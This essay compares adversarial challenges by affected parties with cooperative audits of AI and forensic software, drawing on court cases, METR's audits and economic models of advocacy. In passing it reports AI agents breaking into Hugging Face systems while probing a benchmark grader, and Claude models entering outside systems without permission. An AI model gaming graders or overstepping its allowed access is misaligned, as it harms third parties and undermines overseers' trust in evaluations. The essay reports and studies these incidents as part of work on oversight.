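# Adversarial scrutiny of AI systems by affected parties

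## What adversarial scrutiny is and how it differs from a cooperative audit

Adversarial scrutiny is the examination of a system by someone who gains from finding flaws in it. Most AI system checks are instead done by the developer, or by an outside auditor who has the developer's consent and whom the developer usually pays. Criminal courts have long experience with adversarial scrutiny because a defense lawyer's job is to find flaws in the prosecution's evidence, and a growing share of that evidence comes from software.

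In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey considered the case of a defendant whose lawyers could not examine the DNA analysis software used against him. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along the path Pickett had run. Conventional DNA analysis tied him to the mask. The traces on the guns did not meet the criteria for that method, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more probable a DNA mixture is if a given person contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. According to the program's output, Pickett's DNA was on the revolver.

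TrueAllele was new to New Jersey's courts, and a judge had to decide whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted its method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program. Cybergenetics treated the code as a trade secret and offered to let an expert read the roughly 170,000 lines under supervision and on camera. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading all of it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The two sides could not agree on terms, and in June 2020 the trial judge denied the defense's request. In February 2021 the appellate judges reversed that decision and granted access under a protective order, which limits who may see disclosed material and how they may use it. However,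 *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' own list of rulings, includes two from California appeals courts, in 2015 and 2019, against defendants who wanted the code.

TrueAllele is statistical software, not a chatbot, but the roles in the case recur wherever someone contests an AI system. Pickett was an *affected party*, a person or group whose interests the system's output can harm. His lawyers and their expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, were the *challenger*, the person or body carrying out adversarial scrutiny. They were looking for a *flaw*, meaning an error, a bias, unsafe behavior or a false claim of performance that matters to someone who relies on the system or is subject to it. The judge was the *fact-finder*, who decides whether a claimed flaw is real. In other settings, the fact-finder is a jury, a regulator or a panel. The appellate court granted *protected access*,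 which is access beyond an ordinary user's, with safeguards for the developer's secrets and against retaliation toward the challenger. Retaliation hardly came up for Pickett, but it matters more to a tester whose account the developer can close.

In a *cooperative audit*, the examiner and the system's developer or operator agree on the scope, access and terms. Such an audit can still be rigorous. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an accredited outsider check a system against published criteria, reach a verdict, and disclose at least part of the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for the leading AI companies, would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope as problems emerge. Scrutiny is adversarial when the examiner gains from finding a flaw, so a cooperative audit can also be adversarial.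 A bug bounty, for example, is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, on terms the developer sets.

### Interest and access

Debates about auditing tend to conflate two properties of an examiner, interest and access. Interest is what the examiner stands to gain or lose from a flaw, and it may match the developer's, be neutral, or oppose it. Access is how much of the system the examiner can see, from an ordinary user's view to an insider's. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats access and institutional role as closely related in practice, with outside researchers often sending inputs to a deployed system and reading the outputs, while internal teams may see the model's internals and its training. This seems right as a description of current practice, but access can change while interest stays the same, as it did for Pickett's lawyers after the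 appeal. An opponent can also have some access without a court order. Cybergenetics (2022) gives defense experts a user's access by letting them test the TrueAllele application for free, and maintains that source code is irrelevant to scientific testing.

Most writing on auditors' interests is about independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organization paid by the audited company, as in most third-party algorithm audits today. The highest grade is an auditor whom another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. The scale goes no further than neutrality, and its top grade covers access as well as independence. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the audited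 company, or if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest when that company pays the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors free from commercial or political influence.

Defense counsel would struggle to meet such standards, and a rival laboratory plainly could not. The standards are still right for auditors, because someone who assures the public that a system meets a rule should have no stake in whether it does. Any usefulness a challenger has comes from having a stake in the result.

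The table shows where seven kinds of examiner typically fall on the two scales, though individual cases will differ. A red team, in the first row, is a group assigned to make a system fail in order to reveal its flaws.

| Examiner | Interest | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Company red team | Shared with the developer, despite the assignment to attack | Insider |
| Hired auditor | Neutral by profession, but the developer pays | Whatever the contract grants |
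| Government institute | Neutral toward the company, though governments have aims of their own | By agreement or by law, sometimes well beyond a user's |
| Journalist | Leans toward opposed, since a flaw makes a story | User |
| Bounty hunter | Gains from each valid flaw, on the developer's terms | User, sometimes more |
| Defense counsel | Opposed | A user's or less, unless a court orders more |
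| Rival laboratory | Opposed | User |

A competitor, listed in the last row, may have the strongest commercial reason to look for flaws, but it is also the party a developer most wants to keep its secrets from. In Pickett's case, Cybergenetics' terms excluded any expert with an interest in competing software, and so did the defense's own draft order.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that auditors need data and computing power as well as access to the system. A public defender who has the source code but no budget therefore lacks much of an insider's advantage. The paper adds that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible when a company refuses to open its model.

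### Playing the opponent

A company red team and a defense lawyer do similar work. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) compares defense counsel to white hat hackers, who look for weaknesses in a computer system so that someone can fix them. The paper argues that the defense should choose the tests.

A red team's work resembles a defense lawyer's, but its members have less at stake than a defendant does. They generally earn the same salary whether or not the system breaks. Their employer decides when testing stops and who reads the findings, and a serious flaw found late may delay a release their colleagues have worked on for a year. They may still search hard, out of professional pride or worry about what the system could do, and they can usually see far more than an outsider. But if they miss something, the harm mostly falls on other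 people. A defendant whose lawyer misses something may spend decades in prison, and the system's developer can't stop that lawyer from searching.

Defense counsel's stake in the outcome also belongs partly to someone else. A public defender is bound to the client by professional duty but does not serve the client's sentence. Abebe and colleagues stress that defense counsel are the only people in the American criminal system whose duty is to probe and challenge the prosecution's evidence, as "zealous advocates" and not as neutral inquisitors. The difference between playing an opponent and being one is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on what happens to the examiner, or to the person the examiner works for, when a flaw goes unnoticed.

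### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

In an *adversarial procedure*, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a judge or jury then decides between them. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, a neutral official gathers the evidence, chooses the witnesses and experts, and decides when to stop looking. American criminal trials are close to the adversarial model, and French and German ones are closer to the inquisitorial model.

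Real legal systems mix the two. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the accused, which a purely adversarial system would not require. American judges screen expert methods before a jury hears about them and can appoint their own experts. French and German defense lawyers can question witnesses and ask for further evidence.

A cooperative audit fits neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial model of legal procedure. Like an investigating judge, the auditor isn't trying to win for either side. But an auditor working under contract sees only what the contract provides, and can't compel people to produce documents as the judge can. Evidence that one legal procedure works better than the other is therefore only indirect evidence about AI audits.

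### From notice to repair

A challenge must get through six steps to fix a flaw. Someone must learn that the system was in use, have a motive to search for flaws, obtain access, run tests, and win a ruling, and the ruling must lead to a repair. The success rates of these steps multiply. If, hypothetically, four in five of the challenges that reach each step succeed at it, only about one in four gets through all six.

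People must know that a system was used on them before they can scrutinize it, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Police used face recognition while investigating a 2021 killing in Jersey City, and prosecutors later argued that they need not explain it because it was only an investigative tool and they would not use it at trial. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, writing for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court, held that the State must identify the tools and disclose how the police used them, and added that in most cases a fair trial will require at least that much. The ruling covers criminal defendants. Lesley (2026) follows the title *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* with the question "What About the Rest of Us?" A job applicant rejected by a screening program has no criminal trial and may never learn that the program was used.

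An affected party wants a favorable result and has no particular need for a better program. Miles's own lawyer told the court, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me." Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. He got the charges dropped by showing that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check, but his alibi did not explain why the software had matched the wrong man. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he is now suing the detective.

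Getting access to a system takes time as well as legal argument. In New Jersey's earlier face recognition case, a robbery prosecution, the defendant, Arteaga, asked for details that included the program's error rates, its source code and any changes the analyst had made to the surveillance stills. The trial judge refused in May 2022, and the appeals court sided with Arteaga in June 2023, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Another judge had ordered him held in the county jail until trial. Defendants obtain such material through *discovery*, the legal process that requires one side of a case to disclose material to the other. In *Miles* the court held back the source code until the defendant could show a "particularized need" for it, which is hard to do without yet knowing what the program is.

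The remaining steps are testing, a ruling and repair. Whoever chooses the test cases largely determines which flaws can appear. The fact-finder must then decide whether an apparent flaw is real and whether it matters to the dispute. A ruling may not lead to repair, because a judge who excludes a program's output from one trial protects only that defendant, and the developer may go on selling the same version elsewhere. Pickett's appeal, decided nearly four years after the shooting, settled only the third step and left the trial court to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

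### Three questions in one

Asking whether adversarial scrutiny works better than a cooperative audit can mean three different things.

One way to compare adversarial scrutiny with a cooperative audit is to see which finds more flaws. For the comparison to be fair, both reviewers need the same system, time, money and access. They also need the same rule for which flaws count, since one error that sends people to prison matters more than fifty cosmetic ones. If a defense expert with the source code finds more flaws than an auditor with a user account, the difference may be due to access rather than motive.

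An affected party may also find different flaws than a cooperative auditor would. Abebe and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the remaining 1%. An auditor who reports average accuracy will pass it, while a defendant whose sample falls in the 1% has a strong reason to test those mixtures. A challenger who finds no more flaws than the auditor could therefore still be useful. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses the correlation between one party's misses and another's to analyze AI auditors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose two examiners each miss a given flaw with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With a correlation of 0.5, that probability rises to 0.12. With perfect correlation it is 0.2, so the second examiner adds nothing.

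The last question is which process leads to more accurate decisions. A fact-finder can err by trusting a flawed system or by rejecting a sound one. A longer list of alleged flaws reduces the first error only if the fact-finder can tell which are real. Challengers gain from persuading the fact-finder whether or not they are right. They also have little reason to report favorable findings. For example, the defense will not normally call an expert to testify who examined a program and found it sound.

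## What cooperative audits find and where they stop

A cooperative audit starts with a negotiation, usually between the company and an examiner it picked. Afterwards, the examiner sends a draft to the company, which may have the right to correct it, cut secrets from it or stop its publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AI developers mostly grant inside access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

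### The pymetrics audit

An early and unusually well-documented cooperative audit examined hiring software that the startup pymetrics sold to employers. Applicants played short computer games that measured traits such as attention and appetite for risk. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on how the employer's own successful staff had played, then recommended applicants with similar results. Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited the software, and pymetrics paid for the work. The auditors and pymetrics employees published the results together in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021).

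The audit mainly examined whether pymetrics did what it told its customers. The company said it checked every model against the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American federal agencies use to spot hiring discrimination. Under this rule, the selection rate for each racial, ethnic or gender group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a program recommends 50% of men, for example, it should recommend at least 40% of women. The auditors read the source code to see whether it carried out this check and whether the models used applicants' race or gender as an input. They also looked at whether someone at the company could get a biased model past the safeguards, by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that the software applied the rule as pymetrics had described.

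The agreed scope left out whether the games predict job performance, which a rejected applicant might well have asked about first. American law helps explain the company's priorities, since an employer generally has to justify a hiring test as job-related only if the test has hurt a protected group's chances. The audit also covered only race, ethnicity and gender, so a disabled applicant could learn little from it about whether the games were fair.

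*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a wider pattern of this kind. Auditors inside companies sometimes choose problems that are easy to measure and fix, and critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and the hiring firm HireVue for focusing on fairness while neglecting harder questions such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. The pymetrics auditors were outsiders and stated the scope of their audit openly in their paper. But an employer who heard only that the program had passed an audit could easily have thought the audit covered more than it did.

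### What inside access adds

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has recently carried out several cooperative audits of leading AI companies. One, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

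METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. Part of the evidence was a composite benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

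Much of this was unavailable to outsiders. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for models Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees got access to them. Anthropic's researchers could also explain what the numbers meant. One of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now tried far more. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's access also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

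Inside access can also change the explanation of an incident. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts how three investigators working for METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. Their account, more than 90 pages long, describes the break-in as reconnaissance within a much larger effort by the agents to work out how a benchmark's grader would judge them. Hugging Face would have struggled to learn that from its own server logs.

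Companies can also fix problems before an audit ends or even starts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one example. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems without permission. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, including one that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's staff, rather than METR, found the fourth incident, but they did so because they were preparing records for an outsider.

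Sharing drafts has a similar use. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR then wrote a second review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. A defense lawyer who found such an error might instead withhold it until cross-examination.

### Where METR disagreed

In the February review, METR also criticized the report's main argument, in which Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR said that the survey behind this claim was small and badly framed, and that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it based on the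 report alone.

Two further reviews examined Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on aims the company did not intend. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the reassurance weakens as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

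In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction nobody could have made from the public version alone.

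### Who controls the text

METR could criticize Anthropic's reasoning but did not fully control what it published. METR's recent reviews state what rights the company under review had over the text, and those rights have varied. Anthropic had the most direct role in the wording of METR (2026), a September summary of tests on the Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The arrangements were different for the investigation at OpenAI and the two later reviews.

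| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Company's right over the text | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI agents | Six days on the premises | Redaction | No cuts that mattered to the conclusions |
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Company data, a questionnaire, an interview and a small set of its own tests | Review and editing | METR approved the final wording |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
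| November, research speed | Interviews and internal data over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was published without redactions, even though Anthropic could have blocked it entirely. The November assessment was redacted far more, even though Anthropic had a narrower right to withhold material. This is probably because the October reviewers had only a written report, while the November team had seen some of the company's most valuable secrets. Greater access gives auditors better grounds for their conclusions, but it can also leave them with more that they cannot publish. Even the October review drew on evidence that readers could not see. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public risk report had led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

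Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and in November described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still give its highest-level conclusions, disclose the cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. A table in the assessment lists that material in general terms. According to Bot Mutiny, the material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

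Anthropic's reason may be good. If the evidence shows how to build better models sooner, publishing it could add to the danger METR was studying. But readers cannot tell a cut that protects a technique from one that spares the company embarrassment, so they have to trust METR to object. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also does not always examine such decisions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered the February report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

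A company can also narrow an audit after it has begun. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A company under a court's discovery order could not withdraw a question on its own.

Another weakness of cooperative audits is that the audited company can control publication of the findings. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, which hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its hiring software. They attribute conflicting accounts of the audit's findings to HireVue's control over publication.

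### How independent the auditor is

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. The November assessment involved a conflict of this kind, because one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

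METR's published criticisms count against the strongest version of this argument, since an auditor fully controlled by Anthropic probably wouldn't have written the October review. But they cannot show whether METR held back other criticisms to protect its access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, while keeping the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR can now see more, but Gyges's main complaint was that Anthropic can withdraw this access.

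*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one. That would ease the problem METR had in November, because a regulator could check whether the hidden evidence supported the published conclusion. The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that supervises American accounting firms.

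The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. It equates the first with the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. It recommends the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the paper considers the top two levels unfeasible for now. So even a very good audit today depends partly on the company's honesty. Some of the paper's authors work at METR and other organizations that assess AI systems and stand to gain work from the plan, but this is no reason to doubt its account of current limits.

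### Changing who pays the auditor

Much stronger evidence on auditors' pay comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Of the 473 factories in the trial, 240 stayed under this system and 233 moved to a new one, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

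Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly dust and soot. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

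The trial strongly supports making auditors independent, but it changed several things together, so its results can't separate the gain due to the new source of pay from the gain due to the repeat measurements. It also did not test adversarial scrutiny, because no auditor in Gujarat earned more by finding a violation. The accuracy bonus rewarded correct low and high readings equally.

The result should be applied to AI with care, because a second technician can measure the same chimney, but nobody can measure in the same way whether a company's safety argument is sound. METR already takes no fee from Anthropic, but it is vulnerable because it needs the company's permission to continue. The Gujarat auditors did not need the factories' permission once the regulator assigned them.

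### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Financial auditing has had independence rules for much longer than AI auditing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed 10% of the cases and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, exposed 7%. Employees exposed 17%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each.

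These figures don't measure how good auditors are at their job, because the study could count only frauds that became public. It missed schemes that an auditor stopped or that a manager never tried for fear of the audit. Auditing accounts is also a broader task than looking for fraud. Still, even with professional access to companies' books, auditors were not the main group exposing fraud. Employees often knew about a fraud from their daily work, without having to ask for the right document. Engineers at AI companies have a similar advantage over visiting auditors, who may learn about a problem only if an engineer mentions it.

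Money appears to affect whether employees speak up. American law gives people who expose fraud against the federal government a share of the money recovered, and such cases are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The comparison is observational, and health care differs from other industries in ways besides the rewards.

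## Why a party with a stake may search harder than a neutral auditor

A flaw in an AI system usually takes work to find, unlike a fraud that employees already know about, and nobody can easily see how hard an examiner looked. In an influential paper, *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) proposed motivating such work by hiring two people with opposite goals instead of one neutral person. Tirole (1993) had already set out the arithmetic in *The Internal Organization of Government*, the written version of an Oxford lecture.

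### One investigator or two advocates

In the model, a decision maker can favor cause A, favor cause B or leave things as they are. Searching for evidence on one side costs the searcher K and succeeds with probability x. If evidence turns up for only one cause, the decision maker favors that cause. If evidence turns up for both, the findings cancel out and the decision maker leaves things as they are, as when no evidence turns up.

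The decision maker cannot observe how hard someone searches for evidence, and a contract cannot describe in advance what would count as good evidence, so pay can depend only on the decision. Tirole's example is a plaintiff's lawyer, whose fee depends on winning and on the damages, not on the quality of the case.

This makes it hard to motivate a single investigator to look on both sides. Paying for an unchanged decision would reward idleness, so suppose the investigator earns w if the decision moves either way and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the investigator chooses how much to search before seeing any result. Searching on one side moves the decision with probability x, for an expected gain of xw − K. Searching on both sides moves it only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search is worthwhile only if

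2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K,

which simplifies to w ≥ K/[x(1 − 2x)]. The required pay grows without limit as x approaches 1/2. From 1/2 upward no pay is enough, because a successful second search is then at least as likely to cancel the first finding as to make up for its absence.

Using two advocates avoids this problem. Each searches for evidence supporting one cause and is paid only if that cause wins, which happens when the advocate finds evidence and the opponent does not. The probability of this is x(1 − x), so the payment for a win must be K/[x(1 − x)] to make searching worthwhile.

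If x = 0.3 and K = 1, the single investigator must be paid 1/(0.3 × 0.4), or about 8.33, whenever the decision moves. This happens 42% of the time, so the investigator's expected pay is 3.5 for work that costs 2. Each advocate must be paid 1/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.76, for winning, which happens 21% of the time. Each advocate's expected pay is therefore 1, and their combined expected pay is exactly 2, the cost of the work.

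Tirole also considers an investigator who earns money for each finding, and one who may throw findings away. The table shows the results for all four arrangements, using the same numbers for each.

| Arrangement | Pay for each success | Total expected pay | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator, paid if the decision moves | 8.33 | 3.50 | 2 |
| Two advocates, each paid if their own cause wins | 4.76 | 2.00 | 2 |
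| One investigator, paid for each finding | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2 |
| One investigator, paid if the decision moves, who may hide findings | 4.76 | 2.43 | 2 |

An investigator who can hide findings costs less than an honest one, because a second discovery no longer puts the pay for the first at risk. But 9% of the time, this investigator finds evidence on both sides and hides the evidence for one of them, which changes a decision that should have stayed the same.

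If the decision maker can pay for each finding, a single investigator costs no more than two advocates. Bug bounties pay this way, and the auditors in Gujarat earned a bonus for readings that a second technician could check. The case for advocates is therefore stronger for a finding whose value is in dispute, such as a gap in a company's safety argument, than for a software error that anyone can reproduce.

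The advantage also depends on how easy evidence is to find. A single investigator's expected pay is 2(1 − x)/(1 − 2x) times the cost of one search. That is 11 times the cost at x = 0.45 but 2.25 times at x = 0.1, compared with 2 times for the advocates. For rare flaws that most searches miss, the model gives little reason to prefer two advocates to one well-paid investigator.

### A decision about an AI system

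Suppose a few hospitals are trying out a program that reads chest scans. A regulator can release it to all hospitals, restrict it, or leave the trial as it is. Evidence that the program catches cancers that doctors miss favors release, and evidence that it fails on some group of patients favors restriction. An auditor who finds both gives the regulator a mixed report, and the trial continues, as it would have if the auditor had done almost nothing. An auditor whose reputation depends on changing the regulator's decision therefore has a reason to stop after the first solid finding.

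Real auditors mostly earn a fixed fee. In the model, a fixed fee would produce no effort because the investigator cares only about money. But real auditors also have professional pride and reputations to protect, and clients can read their reports. Tirole concedes that he overstates the role of pay tied to decisions to study its effects, and that people close to a decision often remember who made a good case.

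The program's developer already advocates for release and has money and inside access. Under the model, the remedy here is to add a challenger with the opposite goal. An auditor could still check the work of both.

The argument also depends on the regulator having only three options. If the regulator can order a repair and then release the program, finding both kinds of evidence leads to a different decision than finding nothing, so pay can reward finding both. A judge who must either admit or exclude a program's output has only two options, with no middle course to take when the evidence conflicts.

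### When the search takes time

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives advocates two rounds to search for evidence. Suppose the advocate for release finds evidence in the first round and the advocate for restriction finds none. The advocate for restriction can then at best restore the status quo, and will give up if paid only for winning. To keep both sides searching, the decision maker must also pay for a draw, but this lets an advocate earn something without working. A failed first round also makes success in the second less likely, because the evidence may not exist.

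These changes can remove the savings. Suppose evidence for each side exists with probability 0.6 and each round of search finds existing evidence half the time. The first round succeeds with probability 0.3, as before, but if it fails, the second succeeds with probability of only about 0.21. If a round costs 1, the formulas of Beniers and colleagues require paying an advocate about 4.67 for a draw and 9.33 for a win. Each advocate then expects to be paid about 4.67 for work that costs 1.7 on average.

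The two sides can instead take turns. The decision maker waits for the first advocate's result before setting the second advocate's pay, so neither earns more than the cost of searching. The drawback is that either each side gets only one round or the decision takes longer.

Taking turns also saves effort when the choice is yes or no. A decision maker inclined to say no needs a challenger only after someone has made a case for yes. Criminal courts already work roughly this way with forensic software. Pickett's lawyers, for example, had no reason to examine TrueAllele until the State relied on it.

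### A stake instead of a wage

Affected parties already have a reason to search, so the decision maker does not have to pay to create one. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends Dewatripont and Tirole's work, finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

In the simple model, suppose a patients' group gains g whenever its evidence moves the decision one step its way, either from release to a continued trial or from a continued trial to restriction. The group's finding always moves the decision one step, whatever the developer has found, so it will search if xg is at least K. With x = 0.3 and K = 1, g must be at least about 3.33. The group will keep searching after the developer has found something, because a draw (a continued trial) is better for it than a loss (release). It values a win (restriction) twice as much as a draw, the same ratio that Beniers and colleagues had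 to build into their advocates' pay.

The same condition explains why many affected parties will not search. If a hiring program harms each of a million applicants slightly, none of them may have a big enough stake to investigate alone, even though their combined loss is large. Poor access also weakens the motive. If a challenger with only a user's view has a 5% chance of finding the flaw instead of 30%, the stake must be 20 instead of 3.33 to justify searching. Even a party with a large stake may be unable to afford an expert. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) points out that private wealth limits what the parties spend on investigation under adversarial procedure.

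### Hidden and forged evidence

Beniers and colleagues, like Dewatripont and Tirole, assume that advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence. Concealment would do no harm in the basic model, because each advocate can find evidence only for their own side. Tirole considers what happens when an advocate may also find evidence for the opponent. For instance, an environment ministry may learn that a kind of pollution is expensive to curb and not disclose it. The decision maker may then leave things as they are because one side hid what it found and the other found nothing.

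Hiding evidence is easy in AI testing, even when every reported number is true. A challenger can send a chatbot ten thousand questions and report the twenty worst answers, and a developer can run a dozen benchmarks and publish the best three. Requiring each side to list its tests before running them would make this harder, but the developer would also learn where the challenger plans to look.

Evidence is hard to fake when the other side can repeat the test, but that may not be possible if the developer has since changed the system or only one side holds the logs. In Emons and Fluet's (2009) model, parties can misrepresent evidence in their own favor at a cost, and the two sides never both testify. One party testifies if the evidence strongly favors it, and neither does if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. Under these assumptions, adversarial procedure is better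 in some circumstances and inquisitorial procedure in others.

*Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* argues that a legal system would probably not do best with evidence that nobody can falsify, even where it is available. In Sanchirico's model, evidence deters bad conduct if it costs more to produce for someone who behaved badly. By that reasoning, test logs can be useful even though a developer could fake them, if faking them convincingly costs much more than running the tests. But this argument is about deterrence, and a defendant needs to know whether the logs in the case are real.

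### Skeptical and naive fact-finders

Tirole also assumes that the decision maker uses the available evidence correctly, and calls this a strong assumption. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) looks more closely at how decision makers use evidence. In its model, the parties already have the relevant information, and can withhold it but not lie about it.

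A sophisticated and well-informed fact-finder may not need competing parties. Suppose a developer shows that its program is right at least 90% of the time and doesn't mention a stricter 95% standard. A judge who knows that the developer also tested the program against the stricter standard can infer that it failed to meet it. The inference is much weaker if the developer may never have run that test.

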